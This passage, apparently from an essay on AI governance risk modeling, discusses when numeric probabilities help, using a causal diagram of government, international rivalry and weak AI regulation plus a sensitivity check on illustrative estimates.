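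Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue for using numbers because a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than one containing a figure, so people learn less from it. They deal with uncertainty by asking for a range as well as a best guess. However, they developed their method on cyberattacks and don't claim that it suits diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. The influence of rivalry on legislation looks at least as diffuse.

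The objection is right that nobody should choose between two policies because one gives 0.56 and the other 0.58. But most of the benefit of the common-cause example comes from the diagram, which a team can draw without any numbers. Murray and colleagues also think that building a model is useful before anyone quantifies it. A team that draws arrows from the government to both rivalry and rules learns that easing the rivalry might not bring stricter rules, and it can then write a better story.

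When someone needs numbers, the team can report only the conclusions that hold even if its estimates change a lot. Suppose the team has badly underestimated the link, and ending the rivalry would lower the probability of weak rules by 0.20 under either kind of government. Ending the rivalry would then reduce the overall probability of weak rules by 0.14, while replacing the deregulating government would reduce it by 0.25. Replacing the government still has the larger effect, but that conclusion depends on the assumed difference between governments, which the team should also vary. The team could then report that a change of government probably matters more than an end to the rivalry, which is clear enough for ministers to use and critics to dispute. For a half-day workshop meant only to get officials talking, a diagram with plus and minus signs on its arrows is enough.
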